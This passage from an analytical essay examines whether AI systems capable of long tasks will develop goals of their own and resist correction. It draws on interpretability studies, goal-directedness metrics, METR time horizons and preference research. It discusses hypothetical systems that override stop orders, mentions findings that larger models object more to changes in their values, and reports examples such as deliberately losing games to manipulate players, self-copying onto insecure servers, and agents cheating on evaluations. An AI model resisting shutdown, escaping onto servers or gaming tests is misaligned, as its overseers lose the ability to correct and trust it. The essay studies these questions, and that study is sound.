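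The argument depends mostly on the second step, which repeats Yudkowsky's point about rulebooks. Suppose a project has 40 stages and each can go wrong in 10 ways. There are then 10⁴⁰ possible combinations of problems, but if the right response at one stage doesn't depend on what went wrong at the others, 400 stored responses are enough to handle them all. Memorising fails only if the problems interact or are of a kind that never came up in training. New science probably has plenty of both. It is much less clear that most profitable work does, and a large network can store far more than 400 responses.

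Researchers can test this by leaving a whole class of obstacles out of a system's training and seeing how well it copes with them. If it copes, they can give it more time to compute before it acts, which should help a system that works out its responses on the spot but not one that looks them up. They can also let one system choose what to learn, have people choose for another, and measure how far the second falls behind. Gillen and Barnett thought that the language models of 2024 could pass for consequentialists on familiar problems but relatively often failed to do so on new ones. Their argument would look doubtful if later models became good at new problems and such experiments showed that these models were still looking up their answers.

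They expect competence to spread because, they argue, a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another from roughly the same reference class. This argument is harder to test because they don't say how to tell whether a stop order belongs in the same class as a burst pipe.

### What researchers have found inside networks

Interpretability researchers look for mechanisms directly. They often begin with a probe, a small program trained to read some fact from the network's internal activity, such as the move the network will make after its next one. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network might not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers change the activity and see whether the output changes as it would if the network were using that information.

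An early study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), examined Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess program based on a neural network. The full program searches through possible moves with a procedure that people wrote, so the researchers excluded that search and studied only the network that suggests moves in a single pass. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network could solve and a weaker one could not.

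A probe could read off the player's best move after the opponent's reply with 92 per cent accuracy. The network was also using this information. Replacing its activity on the square where that later move would land reduced its confidence in the correct first move by an amount that would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. Replacing the activity on most other squares had much less effect.

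This is good evidence that the network represents where the game is going before it moves. It isn't evidence of a search, because the experiments followed only the best line of play in each puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied alternative lines using 609 puzzles chosen for that purpose. Interfering with the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the trace of the seventh was faint. How the network looked ahead varied a great deal with the type of position, which suggests a collection of specialised tricks at least as much as one general procedure.

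*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a later paper, complicates the mechanistic reading. It reports 8,648 puzzles that Leela's network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final answer, even though the look-ahead works normally. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and many of the solutions involve giving up a piece, but the last layers favour safer moves and override the correct solutions. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from this preference for safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

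The network also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. So the network can predict what will happen and rank the results, but it still sometimes chooses its move on some other basis. The late layers make it a much stronger player overall, so playing cautiously is usually sensible. But someone who found the look-ahead and the ranking, and assumed the network would always act on them, would have made thousands of wrong predictions.

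The most complete case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this network, which had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no planning procedure or model of the game. The researchers decided beforehand that the network would count as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

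For every square of the board, their probes could read from the network which way it was going to move and which way it was going to push each box. The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares until they met. Some plans began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and then changed. When the network had to stand still for the first five steps, its plans improved during that time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest because it comes mostly from watching examples like these.

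To check that the network acted on the plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that its plan used the long one. When they altered the plan for the player's own route, the network took the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer they altered. Altering the plan for a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts. Random changes of similar size worked in 4 to 34 per cent.

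Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how a network of the same design does this. Parts of the network, which they call path channels, store its planned moves. The connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they amount to part of a model of the game. Obstacles send a negative signal back along a path, which erases its last few steps, and when two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the memory of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to strengthen it by hand, after which a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 one.

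In 2025, researchers at Anthropic also reported planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, words such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active inside it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So a system that produces one word at a time can still select a later word in advance and write towards it, at least within a line.

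| System | Model of consequences | Ranking | Search | Tasks it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network | Yes, a few moves ahead in some positions | Yes, in an output that its designers added | Some evidence that it compares lines of play | Chess |
| Sokoban network | Part of one | Stronger paths suppress weaker ones | Yes, forward from boxes and backward from marked squares | Sokoban |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Represents possible rhymes before writing the line | Not shown | Holds more than one candidate at once | Rhyming verse, so far |

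These results show that trained networks can do more than match patterns, and that training can produce the machinery of a consequentialist even if nobody asks for it. But the researchers chose games and puzzles in which planning was likely to help, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The mechanistic reading is about general competence, so it would be much better supported by evidence that a network uses a single mechanism to plan bridges, experiments and dinner parties. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

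### What would refute it

If researchers look for search inside a highly capable system and don't find it, a defender of the claim can reasonably answer that the tools weren't good enough, since Leela's network was looking ahead before anyone could show it.

The search may also happen outside the network. Many language-model agents write out several plans, describe where each would lead, and pick one. If this text guides what they do, then the model of outcomes, the ranking and the search are all partly in the text, and we should count it as part of the system. The mechanistic reading is then easier to confirm for such agents. It is also less alarming, because the ranking may come from the user's instructions and change when those instructions change.

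To refute the claim, someone would therefore have to find a system that passes the agreed test of competence, including on kinds of problem left out of its training, and explain how it succeeds without all three parts. The missing part is more likely to be the search than the model, because the theorem of Richens and colleagues makes it hard to see how a system could do so well without representing what its actions lead to. The system might represent a great deal about consequences and still act on learned habits, as Leela's network does when it plays a safe move and misses a checkmate.

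Taufeeque and colleagues disabled the parts of a small network that stored its plans, and it solved far fewer puzzles. A similar experiment on a general-purpose system would be a decisive test of the mechanistic reading. Researchers would block every comparison between possible futures, both in the system's network and in its written reasoning. If the system still finished its year-long projects as often as before, the mechanistic reading would be false.

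## Can the claim be restated as one about disposition?

A council that wants its bridge-building system to stop work needs to know what the system will do when the order arrives, not whether it contains a search process. So a defender of the competence argument can set aside the system's internal workings and make a claim about its behaviour, as Soares does, provided the claim covers the behaviour that worries people.

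Such a claim describes a disposition, which is a fact about what something would do if circumstances changed. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. On the dispositional reading, a system is a consequentialist if it would keep steering towards the same outcome through four kinds of change. The table applies these to the town's footbridge, comparing a system that has the bridge as its own goal with one whose only goal is to do whatever the town currently asks.

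| What changes | System that independently wants the bridge | System that wants to do what the town asks |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle appears: the steel supplier goes bankrupt | Finds other steel | Finds other steel |
| The instructions change: the next job is a ferry | Works towards another bridge | Runs the ferry |
| The context changes: the town puts the system in charge of its buses | Uses the buses to get bridges built | Runs the buses |
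| The obstacle is a correction: the council orders it to stop halfway | Prevents the order or gets round it | Stops |

The two systems behave identically in the first row, the only row that Soares's behaviourist definition clearly covers. We could stretch the definition to count a new instruction as another starting setup and a stop order as another obstacle. But then success at long projects would no longer imply wanting, because the system in the last column succeeds at them without meeting the stretched definition.

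The other three rows are separate predictions, so a system could fit some and not others. Some human builders will take any commission but can't bear to leave one unfinished. An AI system like that would willingly run the ferry as its next job but still resist an order to abandon the bridge, so Christiano's test of asking for Y instead of X might not reveal that resistance.

The restated claim is that AI systems trained to a given level of competence at long tasks, without special training to accept correction, will behave as the middle column describes. It applies whether they do so by searching, by habit or by looking up answers in an enormous table. If we fix the level of competence beforehand, the claim could turn out to be false.

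### Two systems with the same record

Suppose two systems are equally good at getting past ordinary obstacles, such as floods and bankruptcies, but respond differently when the people responsible for them intervene.

| | Ordinary obstacles overcome | Corrections overridden |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 2% |
| System B | 90% | 70% |

The competence argument predicts that a system with the first number will look like B. Its critics say that A is possible.

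A single score for "overcoming obstacles" would almost completely hide the fact that B ignores most orders to stop while A obeys nearly all of them. If one obstacle in fifty is a correction, A gets past about 88.2 per cent of all obstacles (0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 2%) and B gets past 89.6 per cent.

Watching them deal with more floods doesn't help either. A and B are equally likely to succeed each time, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many successes we record. We learn much more by trying to correct a system of unknown type. If it overrides the correction, the odds that it is a B rise by a factor of 0.70/0.02 = 35. If it accepts the correction, the odds that it is an A rise by a factor of 0.98/0.30, or about 3.3, and five independent acceptances raise them by a factor of about 370.

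Whoever runs the test has to decide in advance what counts as a correction. If a rival contractor forges an order from the council, we would want the system to ignore it. The forgery belongs in the first column because the forger isn't responsible for the system. A's 2 per cent might consist entirely of real orders that it mistook for forgeries, which would be a different fault from giving the bridge too much weight.

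When pressed, Yudkowsky and Soares usually say that capable systems resist by default. One system like A wouldn't refute that claim, especially if its developers had trained it hard to accept orders. To test it, we need the second number for many systems and a record of how developers trained them. If the competence argument is right, the second number should rise as systems learn to overcome harder obstacles, unless developers do something specific to hold it down. Researchers have begun to run shutdown experiments on language models, which give roughly this kind of figure.

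### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"?

The third row, a change of context, is the hardest to test, because a system may behave well in every context its developers can try but differently in one they can't. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked Yudkowsky about this in an online follow-up to the conversations with Ngo.

Alexander and Yudkowsky began with a child whose parents punish him for stealing. In a story psychologists tell, he learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", two rules that produce the same behaviour while his parents are watching. Alexander said that most people end up with a real aversion to stealing, while a few learn only the second rule. He took Yudkowsky to expect AI systems to learn only the second, and asked why.

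Yudkowsky answered that children are born with machinery for developing morals, and that an AI system trained by anything like current methods won't have it. He compared this to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold doesn't contain the instructions for making fur, so another species in the same cold may grow none. Similarly, a punishment that produces honesty in a child may produce something else in a neural network.

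Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. Perhaps a five-year-old considers both rules, but he is so bad at stealing that his parents catch him even when he thinks they won't. He settles on "never steal" and doesn't test it again. Yudkowsky rejected this as an account of children. People solve a logic puzzle better when it is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers, and he took this as evidence that we are born with ways of thinking about cheating. But he agreed that a child could learn never to press a red button, and never find out that pressing it is fine if you also press a blue one.

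That concession seems more important for AI than the objection, because the objection depends on what humans are born with, while the red button only requires a learner that stops experimenting. A system that is too weak to get around a stop order during training might learn to obey, and keep obeying once it is strong enough not to. Or it might go on experimenting, since training can include far more attempts than a childhood. We can't work out which from Yudkowsky's argument, but we could find out by experiment.

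Alexander also asked about an AI system that developers reward for achievements in the video game Minecraft, such as finding diamonds or slaying dragons. Would it become a "laser-like consequentialist" about the next achievement, or acquire separate drives for useful things like food and tools? Yudkowsky distinguished two cases. If the system can only play Minecraft, he expected training to remove any drive that noticeably got in the way of achievements, so long as later games resembled the training games. If it has general intelligence, he thought developers might get away with the same method under certain conditions:

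- The environment in which they use it behaves exactly like the one in which they trained it.
- Nothing it does in training can kill them or break the larger system around it.
- The reward captures everything they want.
- The system doesn't exceed human-level general intelligence.

He thought that no task capable of saving the world from other AI systems meets these conditions. That explains why a change of context worries him, but it doesn't predict what the Minecraft player would do after the change. Inside the game, a single aim and a bundle of drives that serve it can look the same. To tell them apart, we would have to move the system to a world where getting food and tools no longer helps it get diamonds, and see which it pursues.

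Yudkowsky's most concrete remarks were about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. He called it "relatively narrowly consequentialist", even though it searches through possible moves. Alexander asked what it was missing, and he described three things that a more dangerous system might do. It might lose to some human players on purpose, so that they think they have a chance and play more games for it to win. It might copy itself onto poorly defended servers and play there. Or it might rewrite parts of its own code and keep the versions that won more often. He specified that the first two would have to arise without explicit training.

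Those two are good tests of the third row because they concern whether the pursuit of winning extends beyond the board. Alexander then wondered whether AlphaGo was already about as consequentialist as its general capabilities allowed, and whether it would be a tautology to say so. "Mmmmaaaaybe?" Yudkowsky replied, and suggested that the main limit was the narrow range of things AlphaGo was consequentialist about.

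Alexander had a point. If we always measure a system's consequentialism relative to what it can do, AlphaGo's failure to copy itself isn't evidence against the claim, and neither is the same failure in any later system whose abilities are in doubt. A useful test needs a system that has been shown to know what a server is and to be able to copy itself to one, and that has been told only to win at Go. If such systems mostly don't copy themselves, pursuit doesn't spread as readily as the claim in the third row requires.

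### Putting a number on goal pursuit

Several researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) discusses two earlier attempts and then proposes a new measure.

Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared describing a system as an "agent", which usually takes the best action for some goal and occasionally acts at random, with describing it as "just a device". An observer uses how well each description predicts what the system does to work out how probable it is that the system is an agent. Simpler goals start with a higher probability. This deals sensibly with Shah's twitching robot, because a utility function that reproduces a long, irregular series of twitches is about as complicated as the series and so starts with a probability near zero.

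The result depends on which devices we consider. Suppose a mouse finds cheese ten times out of ten, when the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. An agent that heads for the cheese 95 per cent of the time would do this with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and a device that turns at random would do it with probability 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. The mouse therefore looks more like the agent than the random device, but a device that turns towards the stronger smell would do just as well as the agent. To tell that device from an agent, we have to change the setup, for example by blocking the direct route.

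Kenton and colleagues (2023) count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour if its actions were to affect the world differently. A simple thermostat fails this test, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still close the circuit when the room was cold and make the room colder. A traveller who learns that the Oxford coach now goes to Cambridge does adapt, by taking a different coach. The test excludes the things Arbital calls pseudoconsequentialist, provided we don't count redesign or retraining as the system's own adaptation. MacDermott and colleagues object that it gives only a yes or a no, and that somebody has to label the parts of the causal diagram by hand before using it.

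Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is a matter of degree. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. "Maximum entropy" means as random as possible. For every level of success at the goal, they take the most random way of behaving that achieves that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system except the goal and how good it is at it. They then use whichever of these predictions fits best:

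MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *p*(*d* | *x*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *x* is what the system observes, *d* is its choice, *p* is the predicted probability of that choice, and *n* is the number of choices available. The sum covers every decision, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum is over levels of success.

Their example is a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction assigns probability 0.8 to that choice and 0.2 to the other. Its average score, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, and one that wanders at random has an MEG of 0.

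Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. But if we give the twitching robot the utility function Shah wrote for it, it gets the highest possible score for three twitches, 3 × 0.69 ≈ 2.1. So here too we have to choose the goals before we can score the system.

We could use MEG on all four rows of the first table if we pick the right decisions to score. Suppose we measure how goal-directed systems A and B are towards building the bridge, looking only at what they do after a stop order. Each can either carry on, which gets the bridge built, or stop, which doesn't. B carries on 70 per cent of the time and has a MEG of 0.08. A carries on 2 per cent of the time and has a MEG of 0.60.

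So the system that nearly always obeys scores far higher, because MEG treats reliably avoiding an outcome as no less goal-directed than reliably pursuing it. A mouse that always fled from the cheese would also get 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. With that change A gets −0.60 and B 0.08, which is the right order. B's behaviour is alarming, but its score is still tiny because a system that decided by tossing a coin would override half its orders. MEG measures how much a goal explains, so we need the raw rate of overriding to judge how much danger the council faces.

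### Ability and effort

A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Tom Everitt, who worked on MEG, tried to separate the two in a later project. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a goal it has been given. They calculate it as

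GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the system does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. For instance, if random towers average 15 centimetres, and a model could average 17 but actually averages 16.5, it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.

To estimate what a model could do, the researchers gave it each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a handful, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by a random error, typically a tenth of the block's height. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated 10,000 times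 how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that carefully and always picked the two that seemed tallest.

In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers. Any action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and there was a 20 per cent chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. In the hardest version, the heights were also hidden. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

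Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, although none of the tasks involved more than five blocks. They often took too few measurements. Most could estimate a height reasonably well when that was the whole task but did much worse when it was one step in building something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. They seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information, but the difference was too small to be certain. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. How fully a model used its abilities was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from how well it performed.

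That last result is useful to both sides. It means we can measure goal-directedness in this sense separately from competence, so a claim that the two rise together isn't true by definition. The results can't establish whether they do in today's much more capable systems. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because these often made up the environment's replies.

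The score gives little evidence about whether a model would accept correction, since it measures how fully the model pursues a goal that people have supplied. If the instructions were "build the tower, but stop if I tell you to", a fully goal-directed model would stop. But Everitt and colleagues warn that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for an AI system that uses unsafe means to reach a long-term goal. They add that acting ethically often requires being only partially goal-directed, as when someone tries to make money but not by fraud.

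| Approach | What it compares | What it could reveal about the four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Descriptions of a system as an agent and as a device | Whether a goal explains what it does in the situations we record |
| Kenton and colleagues | Behaviour before and after its actions change their effects | Whether it adapts to obstacles and new contexts |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Predictions from a chosen goal and random guesses | Any of the four, if we choose the goal and the decisions well |
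| Everitt and colleagues | What a model does and what it could do | How hard it works at a goal it was given |

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further than these criticisms and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. The value of MEG, for example, depends on which goals and decisions the observer picks. But the competence argument doesn't need an objective measure of goal-directedness, because observers who disagree about whether B "really" has a goal can still count how many stop orders it ignored.

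### Does adaptability predict success at long tasks?

The first step of the competence argument is that long tasks require a system to overcome obstacles. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for evidence of something similar in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a workshop paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They suspected that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before the ability to work independently on long tasks, so they built simple tests aimed at these qualities and compared AI agents' scores with the same agents' scores on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems.

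A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes about ten steps correlated strongly with many that take hundreds. If these results hold up, developers could estimate cheaply how a system will do on work that is expensive to test.

Brown and colleagues call the results preliminary. Their model predicted SWE-bench scores correctly but with large error bars, and they want to test more agents on more tasks. The high correlation also doesn't show that adaptability causes success, because stronger models tend to do better at nearly everything. We would learn more by comparing agents that are equally good at writing code but differ in how readily they adapt.

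Even a causal link would support only the first row, since these tests don't measure what an agent does when someone cancels its work. Adaptability might help with the other rows, because an agent that quickly notices that the rules have changed may also notice that its client has changed his mind. But we can't infer from its test score whether it would then drop the old task.

### Seventy per cent on a novel

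One of the clearest attempts to turn the dispute into a forecast appeared in the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Soares had given a long book series with plenty of foreshadowing as an example of a task that was still too hard for AI. Alex Turner, the researcher who had worked on the tendency to stay switched on, thought this was a good place for predictions that would distinguish Soares's theory from others, and offered two of his own:

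- By 1 December 2025, AI systems would be able to write novels that win at least half of their comparisons with a randomly chosen novel from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be people who didn't know which was which, or language models that agreed with people at least 70 per cent of the time on similar tasks. He gave this a probability of 70 per cent.
- If so, it would be possible to do it with systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4". He gave this 85 per cent.

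Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of 0.70 × 0.85, or about 60 per cent, that a tool-like system will write a competitive novel. Turner expected most of the agency in real systems to come from scaffolds that prompt a model to plan, criticise its plan and carry it out, rather than from the model itself. His third prediction was that when the date came, someone would have a new defence of MIRI's views and a range of people still wouldn't have changed their minds, which is likely in almost any long dispute.

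He admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. Another commenter replied that this was nearly the whole disagreement. The commenter compared asking what separates a tool from an agent to asking what separates living from non-living matter, and wrote that we need many more scientific insights before we can make precise predictions about it. The commenter added that demanding a definition too early would confuse people more than it helped.

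Turner answered that he didn't need a formal boundary, only a bet that people could judge. They could leave the bet unsettled if the result wasn't obvious, or ask a random sample of AI researchers to rate how much the system seemed to want things. He also asked what Soares was looking at when he concluded that GPT models didn't want much. This is a strong reply, because Soares had used the models' lack of wanting as an observation that his theory explained. If he could tell in 2023, without further scientific insights, that those models didn't want much, he should be able to tell when a later system does.

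A third commenter proposed calling a system tool-like if we can't usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world outside its task, and if a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of including a powerful optimiser that resists correction. A calculator meets this definition. The commenter admitted that an idle rock does too, since the definition is meant to separate tools from agents, whether or not they are useful. A larger machine that uses the calculator to pursue some end may not meet it, so the answer depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The commenter thought that language models trained only to predict text mostly met the definition, and that systems trained by rewards for distant results did not.

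The word "unconditional" corresponds to the second row of the first table. If a model writes a novel or a cookbook depending on which it is asked for, its preference about novels is conditional on the request. The second condition refers to correction directly. So this definition, unlike the phrase "as tool-like as GPT-4", could have settled the second half of the forecast, at least if the two sides had agreed on how to sample the behaviour.

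Nobody seems to have judged the first half. The evidence from shorter writing mostly favours Turner. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared passages in which AI models and human writers imitated well-known authors. On quality, they preferred the AI's work for 28 of the 30 authors, with 72 comparisons for each. The AI's share of preferences ranged from 49 per cent for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92 per cent for Cheryl Strayed. Mauk objects in *a simple question about ai and art* that people don't go to a bookshop to buy a paragraph.

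Whole stories are a little closer. The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine* reports on three experiments by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg with 2,587 people in the United States. The experiments used three stories from literary journals and three by ChatGPT. Readers in the first experiment found ChatGPT's stories better and more absorbing, but rated any story higher if told a human had written it. This supports Turner's insistence on judges who don't know who wrote a story. *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, an essay on very short stories, cautions that such stories take quite different skills from novels and that the professionals' entries were bad.

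Corn (2026) reports on a complete novel in *I asked AI to write a novel. It’s not so bad*. He gave Claude a one-paragraph plot about a failed novelist who secretly publishes a book written by AI, and a few minutes later had fifteen chapters, which he judged "not so bad". But he was a single reader who knew that AI had written the book, he didn't compare it with a novel sold in shops, and he published his article eight months after the deadline.

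Even if the AI's novel clearly won, most of the dispute would remain open, because both Soares and his critics can accept that a system that finishes a good novel kept steering towards one. They disagree about what would happen if somebody interrupted it. Suppose a publisher let the system reach chapter twelve, then cancelled the novel and asked for a cookbook instead. A system that wanted only to do what the publisher asked would write the cookbook, but if it wanted the novel independently and could see a way to finish it, we should expect it to continue the novel anyway.

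## What has happened as AI systems took on longer tasks?

Nobody has scored Turner's forecast about novels, but researchers have tracked how well AI systems do on software tasks of different lengths, which allows a partial test of the competence argument. In 2023, Soares said that language models didn't seem to want much because they were bad at long tasks. They have become far better at them since then, so if ability and wanting go together, we should see more wanting.

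The evidence to look for depends on what "wanting" means. Soares and critics such as Christiano both expected systems that do longer tasks to persist more at whatever people assign them. They disagreed about whether such systems would also have stable goals of their own and resist corrections they understood.

| As AI systems do longer tasks | If the competence argument is right | If systems mostly pursue what people ask for |
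|---|---|---|
| Persistence at an assigned task | Rises | Rises |
| A stable goal of the system's own | More common | No more common, unless training happens to produce one |
| Resistance to a correction the system understands | More common, unless developers train against it | Rare, provided the order is clear |

### From four minutes to twelve hours

METR, a non-profit, times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents that succeed are usually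 several times faster than people.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is a 180-fold increase in just under three years, or a doubling about every five months. The increase doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most new figures fell within the old margins of error.

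The latest figures are much less reliable. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR little evidence of what it couldn't do. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if attempts to cheat count as failures, 71 hours if we discard them, and more than 270 if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

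In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that METR's chart covers only software. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the real research tasks AI can complete are far shorter than people have extrapolated from METR's chart.

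*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

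Soares was writing about novel engineering projects, which can take years. A person works roughly 2,000 hours in a year, so the horizon would have to grow from 12 hours by a factor of about 170 to reach a year-long project, nearly as much as it has grown since GPT-4. AI is probably less than halfway there, however, because part of the growth so far was easier than the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Of the 180-fold growth since GPT-4, a factor of 7.5 came from tasks of up to 30 minutes and the remaining factor of 24 from longer ones.

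Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree, like ability, so some of the difference should be visible by now, even though a defender of the competence argument can fairly say that the test isn't over.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that networks trained to solve many novel problems would tend to weigh outcomes by their value and probability. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested something close to this. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented many pairs of these events to 23 language models and asked which event in each pair the model would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

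To see whether a model's answers fit together, they looked for one set of utilities that would reproduce them. Since models don't always give the same answer twice, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the predicted chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below *z*. If *x* has an average utility of 2, *y* has 1 and both have a spread of 1, the model should pick *x* about 76 per cent of the time.

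Such utilities fitted the answers of larger models better. The largest models' preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a model choosing at random between each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes, even when they weren't told the probabilities. For example, the value they gave to a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the weighted average of the values they gave to wins by particular Democratic candidates.

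This result supports Yudkowsky's prediction and counts against the view that language models only repeat a jumble of other people's opinions. It is less clear that it supports the competence argument, because Mazeika and colleagues compared models by size and general-knowledge test scores, not by the length of task they could do. These models were already quite consistent when they were still poor at long tasks. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' preferences resemble one another, and suggest that this is because the models learned from much the same text.

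The method is open to criticism too. Because the researchers swap the order of the options, a model that always picks the first one will look indifferent. So will a model with a gap in its preferences, like the woman who couldn't choose between jobs in Oslo and Lisbon. What a model says it prefers may also differ from what it does. When the researchers asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, even the largest models named their highest-ranked option only a little more than 60 per cent of the time.

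One experiment dealt more directly with correction. The researchers described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, and measured how the model ranked them. For example, a model that strongly prefers a cure for a disease to a pet parrot might be asked about a future in which it prefers the parrot. The researchers counted a model as less corrigible if it objected more to large reversals than to small ones. Larger models were less corrigible by this measure.

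Somebody who accepted the competence argument would have expected this. But a conscientious surgeon would also hate to become someone who doesn't care about her patients, and she may still hand over her scalpel when the hospital suspends her. In the footbridge calculation, this experiment gives some evidence about what a system would lose by being corrected, but none about *w*, the value the system puts on accepting the correction. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values.

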